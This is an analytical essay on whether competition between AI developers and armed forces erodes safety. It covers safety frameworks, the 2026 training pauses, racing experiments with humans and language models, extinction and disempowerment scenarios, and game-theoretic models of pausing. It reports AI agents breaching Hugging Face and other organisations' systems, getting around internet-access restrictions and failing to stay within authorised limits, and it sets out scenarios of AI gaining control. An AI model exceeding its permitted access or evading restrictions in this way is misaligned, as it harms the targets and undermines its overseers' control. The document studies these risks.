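The arguments so far explain why competitors might neglect safety, but they don't establish that competitors do. The best evidence would be a case where a developer or armed force dropped or shortened a safety measure, cited a rival as the reason, and had no other reason that explained the decision equally well. A company that tests for fewer days because it has automated the tests has not given up any safety. A company that cuts testing days to save money may have given up some safety, but not because of its rivals.

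The Uber crash of 2018 is nearly a clear example of competition making developers give up safety, because the engineers who switched off the emergency brake were partly worried about competitors. But they also wanted to impress their new chief executive, so they might have switched it off even without competitors.

The test will miss some cases, because companies have little reason to admit that they cut corners, and a precaution that nobody took leaves no record. It can also mislead, because a company that wanted to save money anyway can blame its rivals. Written safety policies help because outsiders can compare what a company promised with what it later did.

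### What developers have promised

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards for models that could cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, because it could do great harm if somebody stole it or it escaped.

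OpenAI also wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post announcing the framework, that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It reasoned that such a release could make the world so much more dangerous that OpenAI's own precautions would achieve less. If a terrorist can already get help from a rival's model, for example, a refusal from OpenAI's model may make little difference.

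Under OpenAI's own conditions for weakening its safeguards in response to a rival, it must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". Fortune (2025) reported that the provision still drew criticism, including from Max Tegmark.

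The promise to stay more protective than the rival is weaker than it sounds, because the minimum it sets depends on the least careful developer's safeguards. Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 10, and OpenAI was at 8 when a rival released a dangerous model with safeguards at 3. OpenAI could then drop to 4 and keep its promise. If the rival was at 1, OpenAI could drop to 2.

The condition about overall risk offers more protection, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met that condition. Small increases in risk can also add up. If five companies each relax their safeguards after concluding that this would add only 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a disaster, together they add about one point.

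Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions less visibly. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, advises on whether a model's safeguards are good enough, partly by considering the risk that other companies' models already pose. It could therefore accept a weaker safeguard for a new model without anyone formally changing the requirements. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have to announce such a judgement. The company's leaders can also reject the committee's advice.

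By the test, the provision names rivals as a reason to relax safeguards but does not drop any. It is good evidence that OpenAI expected competition to put pressure on its standards, but only weak evidence that the pressure had already lowered them. It would have been worse for OpenAI to keep quiet about the problem and relax its safeguards when that suited the company.

Other changes had the opposite weakness, because OpenAI reduced a precaution without naming a rival. The 2025 framework no longer covered the risk of models being used for mass persuasion. OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and needed solutions across society, and that it would handle the matter through other policies. Even if that decision was wrong, it would not follow that competition caused it.

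The Decoder also mentioned reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI's framework suggests a partly innocent explanation. New techniques let the company improve its models more often, so it wanted automated tests that could keep up, with occasional deeper investigations to check those tests. But a company may release models more often because its rivals do, so competition could still be a cause.

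People inside the company have given more direct testimony. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* cites the resignations in 2024 of several prominent safety researchers, including members of OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligence. The researchers worried that commercial deadlines were taking priority over safety. They were well placed to know, but they may also have had other disagreements with management, and a company can set tight deadlines to please investors as well as to beat a rival.

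Anthropic's policy is stronger evidence that developers give up safety commitments when they compete. In February 2026 the company dropped an earlier promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic's change closely resembles the behaviour in *Racing to the Precipice*, where a team takes fewer precautions when its lead is smaller. Unlike OpenAI's provision, which applies when a rival has released something dangerous, Anthropic's can apply when a rival is close behind, even if that rival is careful.

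A reasonable argument for Anthropic's change is that if a careful developer stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead, and everyone could be in more danger. This argument depends on competition making a lone pause unattractive, so it supports the decision without weakening the case that competition caused it. Anthropic gave up a promise about the future. To know whether it also gave up any actual safety, we have to look at what it and other developers did when they had reason to stop.

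### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. According to Fortune (2026), this was the first time the company had paused any part of its AI development because of safety concerns.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributed the new measures to the July incident and to preliminary evidence that Astra, a model not yet released, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

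Astra gave OpenAI a reason to pause that did not depend on an accident. Under the 2025 framework, the company had to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had worked out suitable safeguards. If OpenAI stopped because a test result triggered this rule, it followed the rule despite the pressure of competition. But if it stopped because its agents had just embarrassed it in public, the pause is much weaker evidence of what the company would do without such an incident.

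OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", as Fortune reported, but also that the incident had shown how urgent they were. In September, another article in Fortune (2026) described the training pause as a response to the incident and linked Astra to further restrictions on security. The two events came within weeks of each other, so outsiders cannot tell whether either alone would have been enough.

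The pause was also limited. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* stressed that OpenAI had not frozen development. Its research continued at speed, and in mid-August it was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of work by a human researcher. OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September. By late October the model was one point behind the leader on a widely used index, so the two-week pause had evidently not pushed OpenAI out of the leading group.

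The new safeguards may have slowed OpenAI more than the pause did. The company monitored its models' written reasoning and internal activity more closely, trained them to behave well at more stages of development, and tightened security around its research systems. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the extra computing for the monitoring at about 20 per cent. If this applied to all of OpenAI's work, the same chips would do about 17 per cent less, a loss of almost nine weeks of computing a year. The actual loss was probably smaller, because the company would not need to monitor everything so closely. But even a fraction of it would be a substantial sacrifice for a company whose rivals are only weeks behind.

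At the same time, OpenAI was rewriting the framework that had required it to stop. The 2025 version had said that the company expected to update it before any model became Critical, so the rewrite is less suspicious than it looks. In May 2026, OpenAI still called the framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). It is fairer to criticise OpenAI for being late, because it had known for more than a year that it would need rules for Critical models and was still writing them when Astra was close to that level.

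Other developers also paused or delayed work. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside evaluations of its models' cyber skills and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. This pause also followed an accident, as Anthropic had disclosed a month earlier that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a model called Muse over safety and security concerns, though he implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down.

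OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint. According to Reuters, the company had planned to release the model in October but shelved it after internal tests showed that it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. OpenAI had also paused more of its training in September, after another agent got around restrictions on internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, confirmed that OpenAI had paused internal training and was still holding back GPT-6.1.

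OpenAI lost ground by holding back its newer model. In the same month, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 pulled well ahead on the index where the two companies had been almost level in October. A company that cared only about first place would have been strongly tempted to release the model. But few customers would want an agent that ignores its instructions, so OpenAI may have been protecting its sales as well as the public. Competition can lead a company to delay a bad product when customers are likely to notice the fault.

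OpenAI kept launching products while it held the model back. According to its news page, *Safety*, it introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a cybersecurity agent, on 5 November and Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, on 9 November. Launching a cybersecurity agent was not in itself a safety lapse, since such an agent can help defenders. By December the UK AI Security Institute had tested a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI had evidently continued to develop the series.

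*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, an economic theory paper, predicts that disasters short of extinction will not deter developers from racing, because the winner would still take everything. The pauses count somewhat against this prediction, since accidents did change companies' behaviour for a few weeks. They do not refute it, because development resumed and the companies still wanted to be first. In another theory paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that even firms that care only about profit will hold back if the risk of a disaster that would ruin them all is high enough, so a pause does not prove that a company has put the public before its profits.

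This evidence depends heavily on what the companies chose to disclose. In early September it emerged that OpenAI had not disclosed an incident in which another group of its agents took over a page on a German wiki. If companies announce their pauses but not all their failures, the public record will make them look more careful than they are.

### Races in the laboratory

An experiment can avoid some of these problems because researchers see every choice and know exactly what each player stood to gain. In the race game run by Fernández Domingos and Han, pairs of people chose each round between safe development and faster, unsafe development. The game shows how useful this method is, but also how much such a game differs from a real company.

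The researchers recruited people online and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after every round, so players could not plan for the last one. The winner received 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. A winner who suffered a setback lost everything earned in the race. The loser kept the few points earned in each round.

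A calculation for a nine-round race, the average length under these rules, shows why a player might be tempted to give up safety. The columns give the maximum chance of a setback, which applied to players who had been unsafe in every round.

| Choices in a nine-round race | Player's expected points, 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
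| Player unsafe once, rival always safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Both players always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

A player could beat an always-safe rival by making one unsafe move, which added little risk even when the maximum risk was 90 per cent. But the rival could respond with two unsafe moves, and so on. If both players ended up making only unsafe moves, they did far worse than two always-safe players when the maximum risk was 60 or 90 per cent. They did slightly better when it was 10 per cent, so taking risks in those races was not a mistake.

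After the first round, people chose the unsafe option 58 per cent of the time. The share was 64 per cent when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent when the maximum was 60 or 90 per cent. People therefore took a lot of risk even where it was likely to cost them money.

The difference between the 10 per cent races and the others is uncertain. It was statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in an analysis that allowed for nationality, other personal traits and the fact that players came in pairs. The researchers added the 10 per cent races later, and 69 per cent of the players in them were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent races.

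Fernández Domingos and Han varied the risk but gave every player a rival, so they could not compare the players with people developing the same technology alone. This is the study's main limitation as evidence on whether competition causes recklessness. Unsafe moves also earned 1.4 points more per round whatever the rival did, and some players may have chosen them for the extra points.

The link between a player's unsafe moves and the rival's previous move suggests that players were reacting to each other, but the researchers warn that it may not be cause and effect. They also review earlier experiments with other kinds of contest, which found that people often take more risks when only the winner gets a large prize or when they are unlikely to win. Those results support the theory, although the effect depended on the details of the contest.

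The game also leaves out the feature that makes an AI race most dangerous, which is that a disaster could hurt everyone. In the game, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. People might be more careful if they could harm strangers, or less careful if strangers would suffer most of the harm. People's behaviour with £2 at stake is also weak evidence of how a chief executive would behave with billions of dollars, a reputation and perhaps a criminal prosecution to think about.

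In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, repeated the game with language models, each playing against a copy of itself. The team compared seven models with the human players over the first five rounds, using 60 records of play for each model.

Under the same rules and the same competition, some models played very cautiously and others very recklessly. GPT-5-nano made the unsafe choice 17 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 per cent, was close to the human figure of 56 per cent, and the three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent.

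An average can also hide how a model plays. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe in almost every round when the risk was low and in almost none when it was high. According to the table above, this is roughly the best policy for two players who always make the same choice. The human players adjusted to the risk much less sharply. The rival's previous move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next, but it was almost useless for predicting what GPT-5-nano did.

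Probably not all such models understand the game. When the researchers tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time. But it worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time, and calculated expected earnings correctly only 17 per cent. Changing the story around the game, but not the rules, shifted the model's share of unsafe choices by up to 34 percentage points.

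Instructions had an even larger effect on some models. Telling a model to play an executive who liked risk, rather than one who avoided it, raised its rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In real companies, a leader's attitude to risk could matter as much as the number of rivals. But a model following instructions is poor evidence of how a real executive would respond to pressure.

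Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. With GPT-5-nano, the unsafe share was 16, 27 and 22 per cent respectively, so it did not rise steadily with the number of rivals. Because adding players also changed the earnings and the length of the instructions, the results do not show whether more competition makes developers less careful.

### Armed forces

Armed forces have a strong reason to hurry, since falling behind an enemy can lose them a war. They also have a reason for caution that many companies lack, because a faulty weapon may kill the soldiers who use it. But that reason is weaker for faults that mainly endanger foreign civilians, or that appear only when two sides' weapons interact in a crisis.

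The US defence department issued a new AI strategy in January 2026. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, called slowness a greater risk than imperfect alignment. Few officials or executives have accepted a safety risk for the sake of speed so explicitly.

Even so, his words do not fully pass the test, because they show a general willingness to accept imperfect systems, not that a particular safeguard was dropped. We would need to know which safety checks or approvals the armed forces then shortened. He may also have had another motive, since American governments have long wanted to buy technology faster, and an official who is tired of slow purchasing can use a foreign rival to win the argument. The statement still matters, because officers who hear it from the defence secretary know he is more likely to forgive them for fielding an imperfect system than for delaying one.

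The department's 2026 dispute with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use of its models is better evidence of a conflict over who controls military AI than of a race to the bottom. Such limits restrict what a customer may do with a model, however reliably it works. A government may want to remove them to keep up with an enemy, but it may also believe that elected leaders, not a private company, should decide how its forces fight. Competition among suppliers would matter if one offered weaker limits to win the department's business.

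The clearest military pressure to give up a safeguard comes directly from an enemy's actions on the battlefield. When an enemy jams the radio links to an army's drones, human approval of attacks becomes harder to keep, and the army has a reason to let the drones attack without it. The reports from Ukraine fit this account, but they are too unclear about human involvement to show how often armies have given up that safeguard.

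Competition does not always lead states to give up safety. Several nuclear-armed states, including the United States and China, have promised to leave decisions about nuclear use to people, although their rivals might gain a few minutes by automating such decisions. This may be because a state gives up little by making that promise as long as it can still retaliate after an attack.

The evidence that competition affects safety commitments is fairly strong. Anthropic's change of policy is the best example among developers, and OpenAI's provision shows that it had prepared for the same pressure. The evidence that competition has led a developer to release a model it knew to be dangerous is much weaker, and OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence against it. Hegseth's statement is strong evidence of what he wanted but weaker evidence of what the armed forces did. Investigators could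 learn more from dated testing plans, which would show whether a company or an armed force cut its tests soon after a rival moved ahead.

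## Could the damage be permanent?

An engineered pandemic that killed a billion people would be one of the worst events in history, but more than seven billion people would survive it. Anyone who claims that such weapons threaten humanity's existence also has to show that the survivors would die or could never rebuild. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides the path to an existential catastrophe into steps. The harm has to spread widely, attempts to stop it have to fail, and attempts to preserve or restore civilisation have to fail too, and each of these steps needs separate evidence.

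Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a worldwide disaster, a 20 per cent chance that it would kill most people, and a 5 per cent chance that the survivors would never recover. The chance of all three is 0.1 per cent. If the survivors had a 50 per cent chance of never recovering, it would be 1 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show that the risk of permanent damage depends as much on the survivors' chance of recovery as on either of the first two probabilities.

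### Could AI kill everyone?

Researchers at RAND tried to answer this question in a study published in May 2025, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project and worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and they tried to disprove it by working out how an AI might use nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change. They examined only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try.

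A RAND study concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads. People live in too many places for the explosions to reach them all, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland. Even if the AI targeted the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. The study found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction" with nuclear weapons, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*.

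A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer's team thought a few thousand survivors could eventually repopulate the world. To leave only 4,000, a disease would have to kill all but one in two million people. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably be almost 100 per cent lethal, and that AI could spread them around the world quickly. But some communities would cut themselves off, and the AI would have to reach them after the pandemic had killed the people who kept its power stations running. The researchers could not tell whether such a pandemic was likely to cause extinction, but they did not rule it out.

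Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer's team calculated that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic the world produces each year, would make the whole planet uninhabitable. According to The Sociable, the researchers called this a "true extinction threat" that might refute their hypothesis, though they were unsure what AI would contribute. An AI race seems unlikely to cause this, because a state that released the gases would doom its own citizens, and a terrorist group would struggle to build and hide enough factories.

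In the Scientific American article, Vermeer says an AI would need four things to kill everyone: the goal of doing so, control of key physical systems such as missile launchers or chemical plants, the ability to win people's help while hiding its plans, and a way to keep running without human help. He thinks somebody could plausibly build such an AI, perhaps unintentionally, but that none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident.

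This is fairly reassuring about races and wars, because neither a careless company seeking customers nor a general trying to win wants everyone dead. A group like the Tokyo sect could want to kill everyone, so its AI would not need to be hostile. But the group would still have to find and kill people in isolated places.

The calculations are more convincing for nuclear weapons, which governments have tested and roughly counted, than for pathogens that nobody has made. Three researchers' failure to find a method is weak evidence that a far more capable AI would fail. An attacker could also combine methods. The researchers acknowledge that a pathogen would not need to be as lethal if the attacker also fired nuclear weapons at the surviving population centres.

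Vermeer opposes halting AI development to avoid such an uncertain danger, because people care a great deal about AI's benefits. That is a judgement about how much risk is worth taking and does not follow from his team's calculations. He would rather reduce the number of nuclear weapons, restrict the most powerful greenhouse gases and improve pandemic surveillance, which would help whether or not AI caused the catastrophe.

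### Is extinction the right test?

Vermeer's team excluded any disaster that left survivors, even the collapse of society. Another RAND report, by Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), also uses "existential risk" to mean the risk of extinction. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) uses the philosopher Toby Ord's wider definition, which also covers a permanent loss of humanity's potential.

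Sienicki and Sienicki describe two ways the damage could be permanent even if people survived. In an irreversible collapse, the survivors could never restore a viable civilisation, even one unlike today's. In permanent disempowerment, humanity would lose its influence over the future for good, even if people remained prosperous. Someone could therefore accept all of RAND's calculations and still believe that weaponised AI poses an existential risk.

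Taking control of people is much easier than killing them all. Most populations surrender long before an enemy has killed everyone, and a would-be dictator doesn't need to search remote islands for survivors. If an AI or a small group gained control of the world, it could also take as long as it liked to kill everyone else, which would largely remove the problem of reaching isolated communities before the power failed.

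This is a good objection to using RAND's study as evidence that AI poses little existential risk, but it assumes that somebody could take and keep control of the world. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still prevent conquest, even a very durable dictatorship would probably govern only part of the world. We can't tell from history whether a dictatorship with obedient robots could last forever, because no past dictator had them.

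### How bad would a nuclear winter be?

Far more people might die from hunger after a nuclear war than from the explosions. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (National Academies, 2025) recounts how scientists in the 1980s began to warn of a nuclear winter. In the scenario it describes, firestorms would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it could block enough sunlight to disrupt farming around the world for several years. Soot can stay in the air much longer above the rain clouds, because rain does not wash it out there.

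The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear War, Nuclear Winter, and Human Extinction* predicts that American or Russian strategic weapons would start fires across thousands or tens of thousands of square miles, that the fires would release many tens of millions of tons of soot and smoke, and that most people would starve.

Other researchers are much less certain. Johns Hopkins APL (2023), a university laboratory that works on military problems, says researchers disagree on two important points: how much material would burn, and how much of the smoke would reach the stratosphere. The answers could determine whether a nuclear winter would be severe, moderate or barely noticeable. The laboratory adds that even a moderate winter could have profound consequences. The Federation's prediction is therefore best treated as a serious possibility, not as the expected result of every nuclear war.

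Even if famine killed 99 per cent of humanity, about 80 million people would survive. Johns Hopkins APL's *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* says people "carelessly" call nuclear war an existential risk. But on the wider definition of existential risk, that criticism is justified only if the survivors would recover.

The number of deaths would also depend on how people responded. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* describes research on moving crops to more suitable places, growing seaweed, building greenhouses and producing protein from microbes in industrial tanks. These measures could save many lives. But the tanks need electricity, and new crops need seeds and transport, so a country with working ports and power stations could do much more than one whose cities had burned.

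All these estimates could become too optimistic if the nuclear powers built many more weapons. An online comment on *nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* notes that the world had more than 70,000 nuclear weapons at the height of the Cold War and could now afford far larger arsenals. At the comment's figure of $20 million per weapon, another 60,000 would cost $1.2 trillion. That is less than two years of American military spending, although missiles to carry them would cost much more. If fear of a rival's AI led to a build-up on that scale, RAND's conclusion about 12,000 warheads would be much less reassuring.

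### Would the survivors rebuild?

Humanity has recovered from disasters, including the Black Death, but none of them destroyed industry everywhere at once. Those recoveries are therefore good evidence that people can survive enormous losses, but weaker evidence that they could rebuild a modern economy without outside help.

Survivors would have some advantages over the people who first built an industrial economy, including books, domesticated crops and metal salvaged from the ruins. But less coal and oil would be easy to extract, and many skills might die with the people who had them. This suggests that recovery is likely if large organised communities survive, but it does not show how long recovery would take.

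Recovery would depend on where the survivors lived as well as how many there were. If a disease killed 99.99 per cent of people everywhere, a town of 10,000 would have one survivor on average, and a city of a million would have 100. The 800,000 survivors worldwide might struggle to find one another. An isolated island where 10,000 people had escaped infection would be a much better place to start again.

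If a population of 800,000 grew by 1 per cent a year, it would reach eight billion in about 930 years. A population of 80 million would take about 460 years. A small population can therefore grow back, but it may have to survive for centuries before it is large again.

According to The Sociable, the RAND study warns that survivors would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. If 800,000 survivors faced a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a disaster that killed them all, their chance of extinction over 930 years would be about 60 per cent. That invented risk is probably too high for the later centuries, when a larger population would be harder to wipe out. But it shows how a first disaster could lead to extinction even if nobody intended it, which makes RAND's finding that extinction would require a deliberate attempt less reassuring.

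### War as a risk factor

A war can also endanger humanity's future without causing a collapse. Ord calls something an "existential risk factor" if it makes an existential catastrophe more likely, even if it is not one itself. A war between great powers could be such a factor because it would destroy trust between governments and push them to build weapons they would otherwise consider too dangerous.

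Suppose that such a war has a 10 per cent chance of happening, and that it would raise the total existential risk from 5 to 15 per cent. The total is then

$$0.9 \times 5\% + 0.1 \times 15\% = 6\%.$$

Without the possibility of war it would be 5 per cent, so war adds one percentage point. These figures are invented too. If the war had a 1 per cent chance of directly causing extinction or permanent collapse, that would account for a tenth of the added point. The rest would come from what people did during and after the war.

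A comment on *nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* gives examples of these indirect effects. A war with Russia might ruin the NATO economies and their supply of chips, leaving China to dominate the world just as powerful AI arrived, which the commenter suggests would make permanent totalitarian rule much more likely. In an all-out war, a state might also release everything in a secret biological arsenal. The commenter considers the danger of lasting totalitarianism far larger than the chance that nuclear winter would kill everyone.

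These effects are plausible but hard to measure, and some could lower the risk instead. A war that destroyed chip factories might delay dangerous AI and give researchers more time to solve the control problem. Frightened governments might cooperate better afterwards. If hostility between the great powers causes both war and reckless AI development, preventing the war would remove only part of the extra risk. The one-point figure assumes the war itself causes the whole increase.

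### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

Ord describes an existential catastrophe as "the decisive moment of human history". Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive view and associates it mainly with a superintelligence that suddenly destroys or overpowers humanity. She contrasts it with accumulative risk, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until another shock causes a collapse it cannot recover from.

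She illustrates accumulative risk with an imaginary world in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made rational public debate almost impossible, hackers use household devices to attack power grids, and laboratories use AI to create deadlier pathogens. Governments watch their citizens closely, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society might survive any one of these problems, but each makes the others harder to deal with. People who no longer trust their government, for example, may ignore its advice during an epidemic.

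The story describes how a collapse could happen but doesn't estimate how likely it is. Societies repair damage, and some become better prepared after a crisis. The risk accumulates only if new disruptions do damage faster than people can repair it. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, but a permanent collapse would still need an explanation of why the last recovery failed.

Among the weapons that AI could make more dangerous, an engineered pathogen comes closest to decisive risk, because a single release could kill people all over the world within months. A nuclear war would also be sudden, but it could follow decades of weapons build-up, which Kasirzadeh compares to accumulative risk because each addition slightly raises the danger of war.

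Cyber weapons fit the accumulative pattern better. Engineers can usually restore a power grid after one attack, but repeated attacks could use up spare equipment and make people lose confidence in public services. A much smaller attack could then cause a lasting breakdown.

Autonomous weapons also seem more likely to do permanent damage gradually than suddenly. A ruler who commanded them could complete a coup in a day, but only because the army had spent years replacing the soldiers who might have stopped it.

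## Can rivals hold back?

Competitors could avoid many of these dangers by slowing down together. The usual objection is that each would then gain by speeding up again, so none could rely on the others. Whether the objection is right depends on how much each side would gain by coming first, how much it would lose in a disaster, and how quickly it would notice a rival cheating.

### From a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma

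In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think supporters of racing see AI this way, and illustrate this with payoffs for two countries. Higher numbers are better, and the rival faces the same choices.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3 | 0 |
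| Country races | 4 | 2 |

If the rival holds back, the country gets 4 by racing ahead and only 3 by holding back. If the rival races, the country gets 2 by racing and nothing by holding back. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, although they would each have got 3 if both had held back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then change three of the numbers. They lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because a race makes catastrophe more likely. They lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because coming first may not bring dominance. They raise the payoff when both hold back from 3 to 5, mainly because cooperation would reduce the dangers of AI without adding to the risk of war.

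| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 5 | 0 |
| Country races | 3 | 1 |

The country now does best by holding back if its rival holds back, and by racing if its rival races. This is a trust dilemma with two stable outcomes, or Nash equilibria. Either both countries hold back or both race, and in each case neither can gain by changing its choice alone.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma because it is so dangerous. A state that understood the risks of losing control or starting a great-power war would rather hold back along with its rival than race ahead alone. They add that their analysis holds even if this preference is mild.

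A country that only mildly preferred holding back together would need much more trust in its rival, however. Let $p$ be the probability that the rival holds back. With the numbers in the second table, holding back is worth $5p$ on average and racing is worth $3p + (1 - p)$, so holding back is better if $p$ is above one third. If the payoff for holding back together were 3.1 instead of 5, $p$ would have to be above about 91 per cent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their numbers matters, so neither threshold is an estimate. But two countries could both want to hold back together and still race, because neither was confident enough that the other would hold back.

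### When a disaster would hurt everyone

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask how bad a disaster would have to be before states chose to pause. In their model, two states each decide whether to race to superintelligence or pause. They assume racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers. A safe victory is worth 1, and in a disaster each state loses $C$, which can be far more than 1.

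A simplified version shows how the choice works. Suppose the states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing, and a state that races always beats one that pauses. One state's average payoffs are then:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | $0.5$ | $-0.15C$ |
| State races | $0.85 - 0.15C$ | $0.425 - 0.15C$ |

If the rival pauses, the state should pause too when $C$ is above about 2.3, meaning that a disaster would be more than about 2.3 times as bad as victory would be good. If the rival races, the state does better by racing too, however large $C$ is, because the risk of disaster is 15 per cent whether or not the state races.

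This cancellation is the central idea of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. The paper describes a "suicide region", in which developers release AI even though they expect to lose by it. If $C$ is 5 in the simplified example and the rival races, racing is worth −0.325 and pausing −0.75, so a developer loses less by racing. In the paper's model, a worse disaster widens the range of conditions in which developers take a losing gamble, rather than deterring them.

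The result depends on the rival going ahead whatever the other developer does, and on the loser getting almost nothing. The paper makes these assumptions because it models a race that is already under way. It contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players decide whether to start a race, and both can hold back if the harm from losing control of AI would outweigh the gain from coming first. The two models are compatible, because a disaster that would deter states from starting a race may not stop them once each is sure the other will continue.

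The cancellation also has to be exact. If a state that paused still had a 10 per cent chance of beating one that raced, pausing would slightly reduce the risk of disaster. It would then be the better choice if the disaster were more than about 22 times as bad as victory would be good. A leader who expected human extinction might well think the disaster was that bad, but one who expected a bad accident probably would not.

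In Roussel and colleagues' full model, both states may pause, both may race, or the outcome may depend on whether they trust each other. The leader may also pause while the laggard races, because the leader fears a disaster and may win even at a slower pace, but the laggard sees a chance to overtake. A race is most likely when the states are nearly level. A smaller advantage for the winner makes a pause easier to sustain, and so does some uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

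Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more realistic because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite polling in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The polling is weak evidence of what a president would do if a rival seemed about to build it. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. These are reasons to check the claims about public fear independently, though not objections to the mathematics.

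### When competitors can respond to each other

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can each develop AI at any speed up to 1 and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed $g$, which is less than 1. The most capable AI poses no danger as long as it stays within what safety research can handle. If it gets ahead, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. The firms can avoid this risk by "pacing", which means developing AI no faster than safety research advances.

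A firm's profits grow at a rate $\alpha$ when it develops AI at full speed, and shrink at a rate $\beta$ when its rival does. If both race, their profits therefore grow at $\alpha - \beta$ a year, and if both pace, at $g(\alpha - \beta)$. Let $\lambda$ be the yearly risk of disaster from racing, and $r$ the rate at which the firms discount future profits. If the firms start level and $\lambda$ is constant, each unit of current profit is worth

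$$\frac{1}{r - g(\alpha - \beta)} \text{ with pacing and } \frac{1}{r - (\alpha - \beta) + \lambda} \text{ with racing.}$$

Pacing together is at least as good as racing together when

$$\lambda \geq (1 - g)(\alpha - \beta).$$

The right-hand side is the growth the firms give up by pacing. For example, if safety research moves at half the firms' top speed ($g = 0.5$) and racing would raise both firms' profits by 10 per cent a year ($\alpha - \beta = 0.1$), pacing lowers their growth by 5 percentage points. Pacing is then worthwhile if racing carries a risk of disaster of at least 5 per cent a year.

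That is a very high risk for everyone else. If the risk were 4 per cent a year, the chance of a disaster within 20 years would be about 55 per cent, but the firms would still prefer to race because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would hold back more readily if they also cared about the harm to society.

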